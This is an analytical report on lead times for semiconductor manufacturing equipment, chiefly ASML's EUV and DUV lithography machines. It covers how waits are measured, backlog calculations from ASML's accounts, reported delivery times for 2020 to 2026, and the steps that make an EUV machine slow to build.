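# Lead times for chipmaking equipment and why rapid expansion may lengthen them

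## Chipmaking machines and what their lead times measure

Fabs are the factories that make computer chips, and their output depends on specialised machines. A small group of companies, the toolmakers, builds these machines largely to order, so a chipmaker that wants another one has to wait. This wait, called the lead time, can exceed a year for the most advanced machines.

People discussing how fast chip production could grow often argue that fabs already wait a long time for equipment, and that a sudden, very large expansion would lengthen the wait more than proportionally. On this view, if orders rose tenfold, the wait would grow more than tenfold.

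ASML (2026), the Dutch company that builds the most advanced lithography machines, took a record €13.2 billion in orders in the last quarter of 2025. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, linked the rise mainly to customers being more confident that AI demand will last. Forecasts of how much computing power AI developers will have in a few years depend partly on how soon fabs can get machines. But the lead times people quote often cover different stretches of time, and a forecaster who confuses them can be wrong by a year, even before considering whether expansion lengthens the wait.

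### What a fab does and who builds its machines

A fab builds chips one layer at a time on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists the steps for a single layer. One machine deposits a film on the wafer, and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive substance. A lithography machine then projects the layer's pattern onto the resist. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and an etching machine uses reactive gases to remove the excess material. The fab may also bombard the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties. Finally, it strips off the remaining resist and starts the next layer. Inspection and measurement machines check the results along the way. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take hundreds of steps and up to six months.

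A fab therefore needs all these machines in the right proportions. A chipmaker with a full set of lithography machines but too few etching machines cannot make full use of the lithography machines, and a new production line cannot start until the last machine it needs arrives.

Lithography machines come in two families. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a very short wavelength, to print the finest and most critical layers of a chip. DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength, and still print most layers, even on advanced chips. The most capable DUV machines are immersion machines, which keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML (2025) recorded sales of 48 EUV machines and 131 immersion machines in its accounts for 2025. Four of the EUV machines were the newest "high-NA" type, whose optics gather light over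 a wider angle to print smaller features.

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. In DUV it competes mainly with two Japanese companies, Canon and Nikon. The large suppliers of deposition and etching machines are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Tokyo Electron also sells equipment for coating wafers with resist and developing it. KLA, another American company, specialises in inspection and measurement. ASML also sells inspection and measurement systems, but on a small scale. In 2025 it sold 208 of them for about €825 million in total, less than the price of four average EUV machines.

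Supply is therefore concentrated everywhere, and most of all in lithography. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts ASML's share at 100% of EUV and about 83% of lithography as a whole. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the markets behind AI on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A market with ten equal firms scores 1,000, and one with a single seller scores 10,000. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and leading-edge lithography scores 10,000. In lithography as a whole, ASML's 83% share contributes nearly 6,900 points, not counting the shares of Canon and Nikon.

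The index measures market concentration, which does not by itself determine lead times, since a monopolist with idle factories could deliver promptly. But concentration can leave buyers without an alternative. If ASML cannot supply an EUV machine this year, no other company can. Akimitsu argues that the danger in such markets is losing the input altogether, because a higher price for it would barely change the cost of the final product. The same reasoning applies to delay, as a fab whose machine arrives two years late must do without it for those two years.

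### The course of one order

A chipmaker gives the toolmaker a forecast of its needs long before it signs anything. ASML meets regularly with customers to discuss their current and future needs, adjusts its plans accordingly, and shares its outlook with its suppliers. These forecasts are not orders. Large customers also sign volume purchase agreements, which can run for up to five years and fix terms and discounts, but ASML says customers generally commit to particular machines through separate sales orders.

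That sales order is the firm order, and most people in the industry would start counting the lead time from it. Most of ASML's contracts require a down payment, and they typically include penalties for cancelling. The order also needs a production slot, and under some contracts the customer pays part of the price when reserving the slot and the rest on delivery and final acceptance.

The parts have their own lead times, which have lengthened as the machines have become more complex. Outside suppliers provide about 80% of ASML's bill of materials, according to ASML, and roughly 900 firms make parts and modules for its products. One of them, the German optics maker Carl Zeiss SMT, limits how many lithography machines ASML can produce.

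Assembly begins in a cleanroom once a machine's production slot comes up and the parts have arrived. Most machines then go through a factory acceptance test. ASML runs this test under conditions that replicate those at the customer's site, and ships the machine only when it meets the contract's specifications or the customer has agreed to waive a shortfall. A failed test can therefore delay shipment of an assembled machine.

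A high-NA machine weighs 150,000 kilograms and ships in 250 crates, according to figures from the chipmaker Intel reported by Tom's Hardware. ASML used to send its machines by air but has begun to send some by sea, which adds weeks. The toolmaker's part of the wait is usually defined as ending at delivery, when the machine is still in crates.

Installation follows, which Intel puts at six months of work by 250 engineers for the high-NA machine. A second test, the site acceptance test, then checks whether the machine performs in the customer's fab as it did in the factory. Next, the chipmaker has to qualify the machine by showing that it and the surrounding process turn out wafers good enough to sell. Qualification can be short for another copy of a familiar machine and very long for a new design. ASML shipped its first high-NA machine to Intel in December 2023. By the end of 2025 customers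 had run more than 400,000 wafers on machines of this type, and ASML still expected their use in high-volume production to begin only in 2027. This is an extreme case because the chipmakers were learning a new technology, so it is a poor guide to how long another copy of an established model would take.

### Build time, lead time and time to output

How long a machine takes depends on which steps in this sequence are counted. In a hypothetical order with round numbers, a chipmaker signs in January and receives a slot thirteen months away. The toolmaker then needs five months to assemble and test the machine, which reaches the fab eighteen months after the signature. Installation and qualification take another six months.

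| Measure | Starts with | Ends with | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build time | Start of work on the machine | Assembly and testing complete | 5 months |
| Lead time | Firm order | Delivery | 18 months |
| Time to output | Firm order | First sellable wafers | 24 months |

A factory manager could correctly give this machine's lead time as five months, a purchasing department as eighteen months, and a fab planner as two years. It would be a mistake to use the factory manager's figure to predict when new chips will reach the market, or to treat the planner's figure as evidence that the machine is slow to build.

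Lead time can also be measured from an earlier start or to a later finish. If the chipmaker in the example had first shared its forecast a year before signing, it could fairly say that it planned for this machine three years ahead. The measurement could also end later, because sellable wafers still have to be made into products. heise online's *Lithography systems*, a report on ASML's record orders, says that on a new production line it takes more than a year from the delivery of a lithography machine until chips reach shops. Much of that time is the fab's own processing, which toolmakers can't shorten by delivering faster.

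The end point also matters because companies can move it. ASML offers some customers what it calls fast shipments, in which the machine leaves the factory before some of the final testing. Engineers finish the tests at the customer's site, where the customer formally accepts the machine. Delivery comes earlier, so the lead time falls, but the time to output falls by less if the same tests still have to be done after delivery. Fast shipments do save the fab some time by cutting out repeated work and idle days. However, a four-week fall in lead time is poor evidence that wafers will come out four weeks sooner.

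Lead times also vary between buyers, which an average does not show. A chipmaker that reserved slots early may receive its next machine within months of confirming the order, while a newcomer that signs on the same day joins the back of the queue. The newcomer's lead time is the relevant one for a sudden expansion, since the additional machines would by definition be ones nobody had reserved slots for.

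### Backlog cover

Toolmakers seldom publish lead times, but many publish their backlog, meaning the orders they have accepted and not yet delivered. Dividing the backlog by the yearly delivery rate gives the backlog cover, the length of the queue in years.

Suppose a toolmaker delivers machines at a steady rate and builds them in the order customers signed. The wait for a new order is then the backlog divided by the delivery rate. If 100 machines are ahead of it and 50 are delivered each year, the wait is two years. This figure already includes build time, because the backlog includes machines still being assembled, so adding five months for assembly would count those months twice.

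ASML reported a backlog of €38.8 billion at the end of 2025 and total sales of €32.7 billion for the year. Dividing the backlog by annual sales gives 1.19 years, or a little over fourteen months.

That result is too low. Total sales include €8.2 billion, a quarter of the total, for service and for upgrades to machines already working in fabs, while ASML's backlog contains only orders for machines (with adjustments for inflation). ASML's *Financial performance*, the finance chapter of its annual report, gives sales of machines alone as €24.5 billion. Dividing the backlog by that figure raises the cover to 1.59 years, or nineteen months, which is five months longer than the first calculation gave.

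The nineteen-month average combines two very different queues, one for EUV machines and one for everything else. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, put the EUV backlog at €25.5 billion in a video interview on the results, and the annual accounts show €11.6 billion of EUV machine sales in 2025. Everything else made up the remaining €13.3 billion of backlog and €12.9 billion of sales.

| Orders counted | Backlog, end of 2025 (€ billion) | Sales in 2025 (€ billion) | Cover |
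|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, divided by all sales including service | 38.8 | 32.7 | 14 months |
| Machines, divided by machine sales | 38.8 | 24.5 | 19 months |
| EUV machines only | 25.5 | 11.6 | 26 months |
| All other machines | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12 months |

The queue for EUV machines was more than twice as long as for the rest of ASML's range. The company recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025 at an average of about €240 million each, so the EUV backlog of €25.5 billion corresponds to roughly 105 machines. The true count was probably lower, because high-NA machines cost more than the average and may make up a larger share of future deliveries than of past ones.

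The row for other machines also groups immersion machines, which fabs need for advanced chips, with simpler DUV models whose sales were falling. ASML sold 78 machines of one older type, KrF, in 2025, down from 152 the year before. A twelve-month average could reflect a long queue for one product and almost none for another.

### Chosen dates, cancellations and changing output

Backlog cover equals the wait only if all customers want their machines as soon as possible, as the simple model assumes. In practice, many order for a date when a building will be ready or a new chip design will go into production. In 2026 the South Korean memory maker SK hynix ordered about 30 EUV machines for $7.9 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that deliveries will be spread over two years. The last of those machines will therefore have a lead time of around two years, but the order alone does not show whether SK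 hynix wanted them sooner.

Futurum Research's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* (2026) likewise notes that ASML's management named the readiness of customers' fabs among the main influences on near-term deliveries. Sometimes a machine is finished before the building that will house it. ASML's accounts cover this case, since the company occasionally invoices a customer for a completed machine and keeps it until the customer asks for it. A long backlog can therefore reflect delays in preparing fabs as well as delays in supplying machines. Outsiders have trouble distinguishing the two because ASML does not disclose the delivery dates behind its orders, as heise online points out.

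ASML's accounts give a rough view of the timing. At the end of 2025 the company had €46.5 billion of contracted work left to perform, a broader total than the backlog because it includes service and upgrades. It expected to record 65% of this as revenue within twelve months. The machine backlog, at nineteen months of cover, implies a similar share of 63%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though the two totals cover different work. A year earlier, ASML had expected to record 59% of €43.3 billion, or about €25.5 billion, within twelve months. Its 2025 sales were €7 billion higher than that, so a good deal of business moved faster than the length of the queue would suggest. Some of the difference will have been routine service and spare parts, and some may have been machines that customers ordered and received within the year or that ASML delivered ahead of plan.

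Orders can also leave the backlog without a delivery. Penalties discourage cancellation, but ASML lists reduced, delayed and cancelled orders among its business risks, and it refunded more in down payments to customers in 2025 than in 2024. Export licensing can block sales too, and China made up about 20% of the backlog. The change in the backlog over 2025 gives a rough estimate of these losses. ASML began the year with €35.9 billion of orders, added €28.0 billion and recorded €24.5 billion of machine sales, which should have left about €39.5 billion, but it reported €38.8 billion. Cancellations may explain part of the gap of about €0.7 billion, but ASML also says that upgrades in the field shifted a substantial amount of EUV revenue from machine sales to services, which would have a similar effect. Either way, the losses were small in 2025. They would be larger if demand collapsed, especially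 if buyers had placed orders they never meant to keep.

ASML's definition of backlog adds a small distortion in the other direction. ASML counts an order as backlog until it records the sale, and it records the sale of a fast shipment only when the customer formally accepts the machine. Some machines in the backlog have therefore already left the factory, and a few may be partly installed in a fab.

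The divisor causes more trouble than any of these, because output changes while customers wait. ASML's machine sales were about €5.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and €7.6 billion in the fourth. The year-end backlog was equal to twenty-one months of sales at the third quarter's pace, but only fifteen months at the fourth quarter's. Neither pace is a very reliable forecast, because a handful of very expensive machines can fall on either side of a quarter's end. Customers who join the queue while output is rising will wait less than the cover on the day they sign, and those who join as a supplier runs into trouble will wait longer. ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026) show total sales of €9.3 billion for that quarter, about 14% above the quarterly average for 2025. If machine sales rose by the same proportion, a buyer who signed at the end of 2025 and expected to wait nineteen months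 overestimated the wait by about two months on average.

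## Delivery times from 2020 to 2026

ASML's accounts give a rough measure of one company's queue. For most other machines, the only public figures are lead times that journalists and market researchers collected from buyers, suppliers and analysts, usually without naming them. These reports show the same broad pattern. A fab typically waited three to six months for a machine before the pandemic, and more than a year in 2021 and 2022. Waits then eased, but by mid-2026 they had climbed back to about a year for many machines. The reports are much less consistent on how long a buyer waited for a particular machine at a particular time.

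### The first rise, 2020 to 2022

Three sources give similar figures for the normal wait. Taiwan News, summarising a Nikkei Asia report, gives an average of three to four months for 2019. *Shortage of chip needed for equipment production exasperating situation* (2021), from the South Korean trade outlet TheElec, gives three to six months for 2020. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demand, Lead Times Soar For 300mm Equipment* (2021) gives the same range as the traditional wait for machines that handle 300-millimetre wafers, the size that advanced fabs use.

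These waits were short partly because of planning. Onto Innovation, which makes inspection and measurement machines, told Semiconductor Engineering that it uses forecasts to start building machines before its large customers send purchase orders.

In April 2021, SemiMedia's *Lead time of semiconductor manufacturing equipment is being extended* (2021) cited a Nikkei Asia report that some lead times had reached twelve months. It listed shortages of wire bonders, wafer dicing machines, chip testers and laser drills, which are mostly used in packaging and testing, after the fab stage. By July, the average lead time for fab machines was fourteen months, according to TheElec.

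The table below gives the main figures up to 2022. Two further sources for that year are *OSAT industry "delivery schedule extended by two-fold"*, from the South Korean trade paper ETNews, and *Material shortages impede semiconductor equipment lead time*, an Evertiq article with estimates by the Taiwanese market researcher TrendForce.

| When | Machines | Lead time | Source | What the figure is |
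|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Chipmaking machines | 3–4 months | Nikkei Asia, via Taiwan News | Average |
| 2020 | Fab machines | 3–6 months | TheElec | Usual range |
| 2021 | EUV | 12–15 months | Semiconductor Engineering | One analyst's estimate |
| 2021 | Immersion DUV | 6–9 months | Semiconductor Engineering | One analyst's estimate |
| 2021 | Etching and deposition | Over 6 months | Semiconductor Engineering | One analyst's estimate |
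| Early 2021 | Fab machines | 10 months | TheElec | Average |
| July 2021 | Fab machines | 14 months | TheElec | Average |
| July 2021 | ASML: ArF (a DUV type), EUV | 24 and 18 months | TheElec | Figure for each product line |
| July 2021 | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | 13 and about 12 months | TheElec | Figure for each company |
| July 2021 | KLA machines that check the alignment of layers | 14 months | TheElec | Figure for one product line |
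| April 2022 | Some machines from four large toolmakers | Up to 18 months | Nikkei Asia | Maximum |
| April 2022 | Some KLA testing machines | Over 20 months | Nikkei Asia, via Taiwan News | Extreme case |
| April 2022 | Packaging and testing | Over 12 months, from 6 | ETNews | Average |
| Mid-2022 | All except EUV | 18–30 months | TrendForce, via Evertiq | Forecast |

Estimates of the lead time for immersion lithography machines in 2021 conflict. CJ Muse, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, told Semiconductor Engineering that he estimated six to nine months. TheElec reported twenty-four months for ASML's ArF machines, which include immersion machines. EUV machines had the longest wait in lithography if Muse's estimate is correct, but TheElec's figure would mean that the older ArF machines did. Lead times were rising that year, so part of the gap may be due to when each estimate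 was made.

Semiconductor Engineering and TheElec may also have measured different periods. Ben Rathsack of Tokyo Electron told Semiconductor Engineering that the company's "manufacturing lead times" for etching and deposition machines were about three months from order to shipment, and that assembly took much less time. TheElec's figure of about twelve months for the company may also include the queue before production.

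Comparing figures from different outlets is therefore a poor way to measure growth in lead times. In April 2022 the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES reported that lead times had passed eighteen months, up from six in mid-2021, which would be a tripling in less than a year. The increase is only about 30% if the starting point is the fourteen months that TheElec reported for summer 2021.

### Where 18, 24 and 30 months came from

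The eighteen-month figure comes from a Nikkei Asia report of 7 April 2022. Windows Central's *New report casts doubt over chip industry's ability to keep up* quotes the report's central sentence, in which toolmakers warned customers of waits of "up to 18 months for some crucial machines". Eighteen months was the maximum, and only for some machines, but other outlets soon reported it less precisely. Windows Central applied the same series of figures to parts for the machines, and 3DTested's *Up to 18 Month Delay for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* gave around eighteen months as an average.

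TheElec published the earliest of the specific reports of twenty-four-month lead times, for ASML's ArF machines. It also wrote, citing people familiar with the matter, that some fab machines took more than two years, but did not say which.

The thirty-month figure comes from two sources. The chairman of Unimicron, a large maker of chip substrates, gave it as the longest wait for machines that make substrates, the small boards on which finished chips sit. Those machines do not process wafers, so his figure is weak evidence about waits for fab equipment. TrendForce projected that waits for fab machines would lengthen to between eighteen and thirty months, with the worst shortage in DUV lithography, followed by deposition and etching. It expected the delays to set back contract chipmakers' expansion plans by only two to nine months, which suggests that many of them had ordered well ahead.

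Company statements from 2022 confirm the shortage but give no number of months. In April, ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company was running at maximum capacity and expected demand to exceed supply well into 2023, according to eeNews Europe's *Lithography equipment in short supply through 2023 says ASML* (2022). In May, Intel's then chief executive, Patrick Gelsinger, said waits for machines for the company's new fab had become considerably longer, according to SemiMedia's *Intel* (2022).

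The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC gave stronger evidence in July by pushing part of its planned spending into 2023 because of equipment delays, as AnandTech's *TSMC and ASML* (2022) reports. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that suppliers' difficulties were "extending tool delivery lead times for both advanced and mature nodes", meaning for both new and older kinds of chip.

ASML's order backlog was growing at that time. In the second quarter of 2022, the company took €8.5 billion in orders and made €5.43 billion in sales, according to Optics & Photonics News' *ASML Books Strong Q2 Gains and Record Orders*. At that quarter's pace of sales, ASML would have needed another seven weeks to work off the difference. The actual time would have been longer because the sales total includes service revenue.

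### The easing after 2022

By mid-2022 TrendForce already saw demand for televisions, phones and computers weakening and unsold stock building up. That would tend to shorten waits for machines, but the best evidence that it did is indirect. Deep News' *Lead Times for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Double as Orders Surge*, published in July 2026, reports that waits for some machines recently lengthened from six months to more than a year. Typical waits must therefore have first fallen below the fourteen to eighteen months of the earlier shortage.

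How far lead times fell is less certain. Deep News describes six months as the lead time "under normal conditions", which could mean what the industry considers normal rather than what buyers experienced in 2024 or 2025. The evidence suggests that waits for many machines shortened substantially, but it does not show when this happened or whether they returned fully to pre-pandemic levels.

ASML's accounts suggest that lead times for lithography machines shortened less. Its backlog at the start of 2025 equalled almost eighteen months of that year's machine sales, and the backlog at the end of the year covered slightly more. Some customers presumably chose late delivery dates, but ASML's normal lead time is clearly longer than six months.

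### The second rise, in 2026

The July accounts concern the five largest toolmakers, which together hold about 70% of the market: Applied Materials, ASML, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. According to Deep News, industry sources said that lead times for these companies' main machines had grown to between 1.5 and 2 times their previous length. *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026) and *半导体扩产遇瓶颈* (东方财富网, 2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, also report delivery times up to twice their earlier levels. These accounts appear to derive from a single Korean report, which TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026) attributes to ETNews, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

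The Korean report also covered smaller companies. At one supplier of TSMC and the American memory maker Micron, lead times for some machines rose from 3–4 months to 6–8 months. Another company's lead times were 1.5 times as long as before, and some of its machines took more than a year. An industry executive said that even toolmakers that had expanded in advance were running at full capacity, while those that had not were repeatedly delivering late.

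In April 2022, ETNews had reported the same increase in lead times for advanced packaging machines, from 3–4 months to 6–8 months. This may be a coincidence, since both reports describe a doubling in round numbers. But anyone who sees the figures without a date could easily attribute them to the wrong shortage.

Chinese toolmakers offered somewhat shorter lead times. TrendForce, citing the Chinese trade site ijiwei, reports that lead times worldwide for conventional etching and deposition machines had doubled to twelve months. AMEC, China's leading maker of etching machines, needed about nine months, and Piotech, which makes deposition machines, about ten. Both were still well above the old norm of three to six months. ijiwei presented the difference as an opportunity for domestic suppliers, so it had some reason to emphasize it.

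Parts were scarce too. In September, Kwon Dong-jun of ETNews reported on three unnamed Korean toolmakers (권, 2026, *반도체 장비 부품 납기 2배로…최대 40개월도 걸려*, roughly "Lead times for chip equipment parts double, with some up to 40 months"). A maker of deposition machines was waiting ten months for parts that used to take four. A maker of packaging machines, which buys its parts within South Korea, was waiting more than six months instead of four. A maker of laser machines faced waits of up to forty months for a key part from Japan. It was willing to pay extra for faster delivery, but the supplier said limited capacity left it little room to speed up.

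The forty-month figure is therefore the longest wait for one part at one company. Two days later DIGITIMES ran Wang (2026), *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months*, whose headline could suggest an industry-wide problem. The wait for a part also differs from the lead time of the machine, because the toolmaker may have the part in stock or have ordered it long before the customer signed. Otherwise, the machine cannot be ready until the part arrives.

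Small toolmakers may also be a poor guide to large ones. During the previous shortage, ETNews' *Explosive facility investment... bottleneck effect in parts industry* reported that foreign parts makers served companies such as Applied Materials and ASML first, leaving Korean toolmakers with fewer parts. If that order still holds, Kwon's three companies were among the last to get parts, and a new buyer might well be too.

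By November the reported waits were longer. Kwon (권, 2026) wrote in *반도체 장비, 3년뒤 계약까지 줄섰다* that machines normally arrive three to six months after a purchase order, but that waits had more than doubled and some items took over two years. The five large toolmakers had nearly completed their supply contracts for 2028, and some had begun to discuss purchase orders for 2029. Kwon attributes this to people in the industry and names no executives from Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron or KLA.

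| When in 2026 | Machines or parts | Lead time | Source | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Main machines of the five largest toolmakers | 1.5–2 times the earlier level; over a year for some, from 6 months | Korean report, via Deep News | Range from unnamed sources |
| July | Some machines of one Korean supplier | 6–8 months, from 3–4 | Korean report, via Deep News | One company |
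| August | Etching and deposition machines | 12 months | ijiwei, via TrendForce | General level |
| August | Etching machines from AMEC | About 9 months | ijiwei, via TrendForce | One company |
| August | Deposition machines from Piotech | About 10 months | ijiwei, via TrendForce | One company |
| August | High-end packaging and testing machines | Over 18 months | ijiwei, via TrendForce | General level |
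| August | Imported radio-frequency power supplies | Up to 24 months | ijiwei, via TrendForce | Maximum for this equipment |
| September | Parts for deposition machines | 10 months, from 4 | Kwon | One toolmaker |
| September | Japanese part for laser machines | Up to 40 months | Kwon | Maximum at one toolmaker |
| November | Chipmaking machines | More than double the normal level; over 2 years for some | Kwon | General level and extreme cases |

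The direction of change is reasonably well established, because buyers, toolmakers and ASML's management all describe it. The exact lead times are less certain, because none of these outlets followed a sample of orders from signature to delivery, and unusual delays are more likely to be reported than on-time deliveries. Much of the Korean evidence also depends on one reporter's contacts, since Kwon wrote the two ETNews articles from 2022 and the two from autumn 2026.

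Spending grew much less than the quoted waits. SEMI, the industry's trade association, expected spending on fab equipment to rise by 15.5% in 2021, when TheElec's average reached fourteen months. For 2026 it forecast growth of 23.2% in sales of all chipmaking equipment, according to Eastmoney. The comparison is weak evidence that waits grow more than proportionally, because sales count only the machines that toolmakers deliver and so understate how far orders have risen when their factories are full.

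The two shortages may also have had different causes. Eastmoney attributes the waits of 2021 and 2022 mainly to disrupted logistics, and those of 2026 to large investments in fabs. This difference affects how well the earlier shortage can predict the effect of a sudden expansion, but it is easy to exaggerate. ETNews also blamed a rush of simultaneous investment in 2022, and TheElec cited both higher spending by chipmakers and toolmakers' trouble getting chips for their own machines.

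### ASML's order book in 2026

ASML's statements are the firmest evidence for 2026 because the company made them to its investors. In July its finance chief, Dassen, said that customers had booked almost all of the 2027 capacity for low-NA EUV machines, the standard type. TrendForce reports that ASML had also received a significant number of orders for 2028, and that demand for immersion machines was similarly strong. Most buyers without a slot in mid-July would have had to wait at least seventeen months, until 2028.

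On 14 October, ASML's Fouquet said that the company's planned output would fall short of customer demand in 2027 and 2028, even though it had already announced a 30% increase in capacity for 2027. *Europe's most valuable company says it cannot build chip kit fast enough* (Ingham, 2026) quotes him as saying that the momentum of the order book had increased from quarter to quarter throughout the year.

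Output was rising at the same time. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) gives ASML's third-quarter sales as €11.7 billion, including €3.3 billion from service and upgrades. That leaves about €8.4 billion for machines, 37% more than in an average quarter of 2025. At this pace, ASML would clear its end-of-2025 backlog in about fourteen months, instead of the nineteen that its 2025 sales implied.

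That does not give the wait for an order placed in October, because other customers had since joined the queue. *ASML Says Its Customers Want More Machines Than It Can Build* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that the October release contains no figure for new orders, so outsiders cannot use it to update the backlog cover and can only calculate the wait under different assumptions. If customers had taken every slot for 2027 but not for 2028, an order placed in mid-October would have taken at least a little over fourteen months to arrive. If 2028 was also full, the minimum would have been about twenty-six months. ASML's warning of a shortfall fits either case, because it compares planned output with what customers want and does not give the number of slots left.

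ASML also benefits when customers believe that machines are scarce. Ehsan quotes its management as saying in July that market conditions gave the company more "flexibility on pricing" than in the past. Talk of a shortage can also encourage customers to commit early. These incentives are a reason to be cautious about ASML's forecast of demand several years out, though the company presumably believes much of it, since it is adding so much capacity.

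Fouquet said that some customers were "expressing an interest" in placing orders for 2029 and even 2030, which is well short of a firm order. The purchase orders for 2029 that Kwon described were also still under discussion. Kwon said that talks over a supply contract normally begin six to twelve months before a machine goes into a fab, but the new ones were starting one to two years earlier than usual. Eastmoney's (东方财富网) account of the same report, *半导体设备景气依旧？* (2026), quotes an executive at a global toolmaker who called discussions three years ahead rare and expected the trend to last until 2030.

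An order signed in November 2026 for delivery in 2029 would have a lead time of 26 to 37 months. But a chipmaker whose building will open in early 2029 doesn't need the machine before then. If the toolmaker could have delivered it in 2028, the order simply reserves a later slot, and the chipmaker isn't delayed. If the chipmaker wanted the machine in early 2028 but could get it only in 2029, the delay is about a year, much less than the lead time. In both cases, a chipmaker without a reservation is worse off because someone else has taken the slot.

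## Why one lithography machine takes so long to build

Even a chipmaker at the front of the queue would wait months for an EUV machine. ASML cannot finish one until other companies deliver its main modules, some of which also take months to make. Manufacturing accounts for only part of the lead times quoted in 2026, and most of the rest is time spent in the queue.

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine is hard to build mainly because of the light it uses. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. A powerful drive laser fires at tiny droplets of molten tin and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light, and the mirrors of the illumination system direct it onto the mask, a plate carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip. The mirrors of the projection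 optics then shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer. Motorised stages move the mask and the wafer in step.

### Making the mirrors

Carl Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor division of Zeiss, makes the mirrors for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each mirror starts as a block of material that barely expands when it warms up. Technicians grind it to shape, polish it and measure the surface. They take a little material off the high spots and measure again, repeating this until the remaining errors are a small fraction of a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre). Because no single material reflects EUV light well enough, they then coat the mirror with dozens of very thin alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and measure it again.

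These steps have to happen in order because each measurement determines how much material to remove next. *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that production takes months and is hard to scale up. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* also reports months of machining for the mirrors in high-NA machines. Neither article gives the number of months or separates the time spent polishing from the time spent coating and measuring.

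The mirrors then go into much larger assemblies. The illumination system of a standard EUV machine has 15,000 parts and weighs 1.5 tons, according to Zeiss. The high-NA version has 25,000 parts and weighs 6 tons, and the high-NA projection optics add more than 40,000 parts and another 12 tons. A single high-NA mirror can weigh several hundred kilograms, about ten times as much as a standard one. To check these mirrors, Zeiss had to build a vacuum chamber that measures 5 by 10 metres, has over 100,000 parts and weighs more than 150 tons.

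Extra floor space shortens none of these steps, as Tom's Hardware points out, but it can let Zeiss work on more mirrors at once. If a mirror took six months and the factory had room for 100 of them, it would finish 200 a year. With room for 200, it would finish 400 a year, although each would still take six months. Output is therefore capped by the number of polishing stations, coating machines, measuring chambers and trained people, and Zeiss needs time to add any of these.

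### The laser, the light source and the stages

Trumpf, a German maker of industrial lasers, supplies the drive laser, which produces a weak pulse of infrared light and strengthens it in a chain of amplifiers. World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon* names Trumpf, Zeiss and the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied Optics and Precision Engineering among ASML's partners in bringing EUV to serial production. heise online cites dependence on Zeiss and Trumpf as a main reason ASML can raise its output only gradually.

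ASML makes the light source itself, mainly in San Diego. This module releases about 50,000 tin droplets a second and holds the collector that gathers the light. Getting the source to work delayed EUV by years, but that delay is a poor guide to how long it takes to build another.

The machine also needs a stage for the mask and two for wafers, so it can measure one wafer while it prints another. The stages have to accelerate hard in a vacuum and still position the wafer to within a few nanometres.

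Published build times for the laser, the light source and the stages are hard to find. Adding them up would overstate the wait, because different teams build the modules at the same time. For example, if the optics took ten months, the laser eight and the stages six, and ASML needed all of them before final assembly, it could begin assembly after ten months. Building the laser faster would not shorten the wait, because the optics would still take ten months.

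### Assembly, testing and rebuilding

Final assembly takes place in a cleanroom bay, a closed-off space with filtered air and the services one machine needs. Engineers join the modules, align them, pump out the air and test the machine. In July 2026, ASML's finance chief, Dassen, said the time from the start of cleanroom production to shipping had been about 22 weeks a few quarters earlier (TNW, *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*). ASML was aiming for 15 to 16 weeks, partly by testing less.

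The machine is too large to ship in one piece, so engineers take it apart again and pack it. At the customer's fab, another team reassembles and realigns it before the site acceptance test.

| Step | Published duration | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping and polishing the mirrors | Months | van Gerven; Zeiss for high-NA, via Tom's Hardware |
| Coating and measuring the mirrors | No separate figure found | |
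| Drive laser | None found | |
| Light source | None found | |
| Stages | None found | |
| Assembly and testing in the cleanroom | About 22 weeks, with a target of 15–16 | ASML's Dassen, via TNW |
| Dismantling and packing | No separate figure found; probably within the 22 weeks | |
| Shipping | None found, though going by sea adds weeks | |
| Installation at the customer's fab | Six months for a high-NA machine | Intel |

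The 22-week figure is the only one here that is precise, recent and from ASML itself. Intel's six-month figure is for the much larger high-NA machine and may overstate the time for a standard one.

### Fixed steps, missing parts and occupied bays

The lead time of an EUV machine has three components: the work that has to happen in sequence, any time ASML spends waiting for parts, and any time it spends waiting for another machine to leave the bay. Rising demand affects these three very differently.

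The minimum lead time depends only on the steps that must be done in sequence. For a buyer at the front of the queue, with all the modules already in ASML's warehouse, the minimum would be about five months at the older pace of 22 weeks. For a machine that nobody had forecast, it would also include the time to make the optics. If that took nine months (an invented figure), the minimum would be fourteen months. Forecasts save buyers a lot of time because Zeiss can start polishing before any chipmaker signs an order.

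At the end of 2025, ASML's EUV backlog covered 26 months. Final assembly and testing would take only about five of those, leaving 21 for earlier steps. Making the mirrors probably takes up some of that time, but it takes months, which wouldn't account for a 21-month wait unless there were also a queue for mirrors. Some of the remaining time is due to customers who chose late delivery dates.

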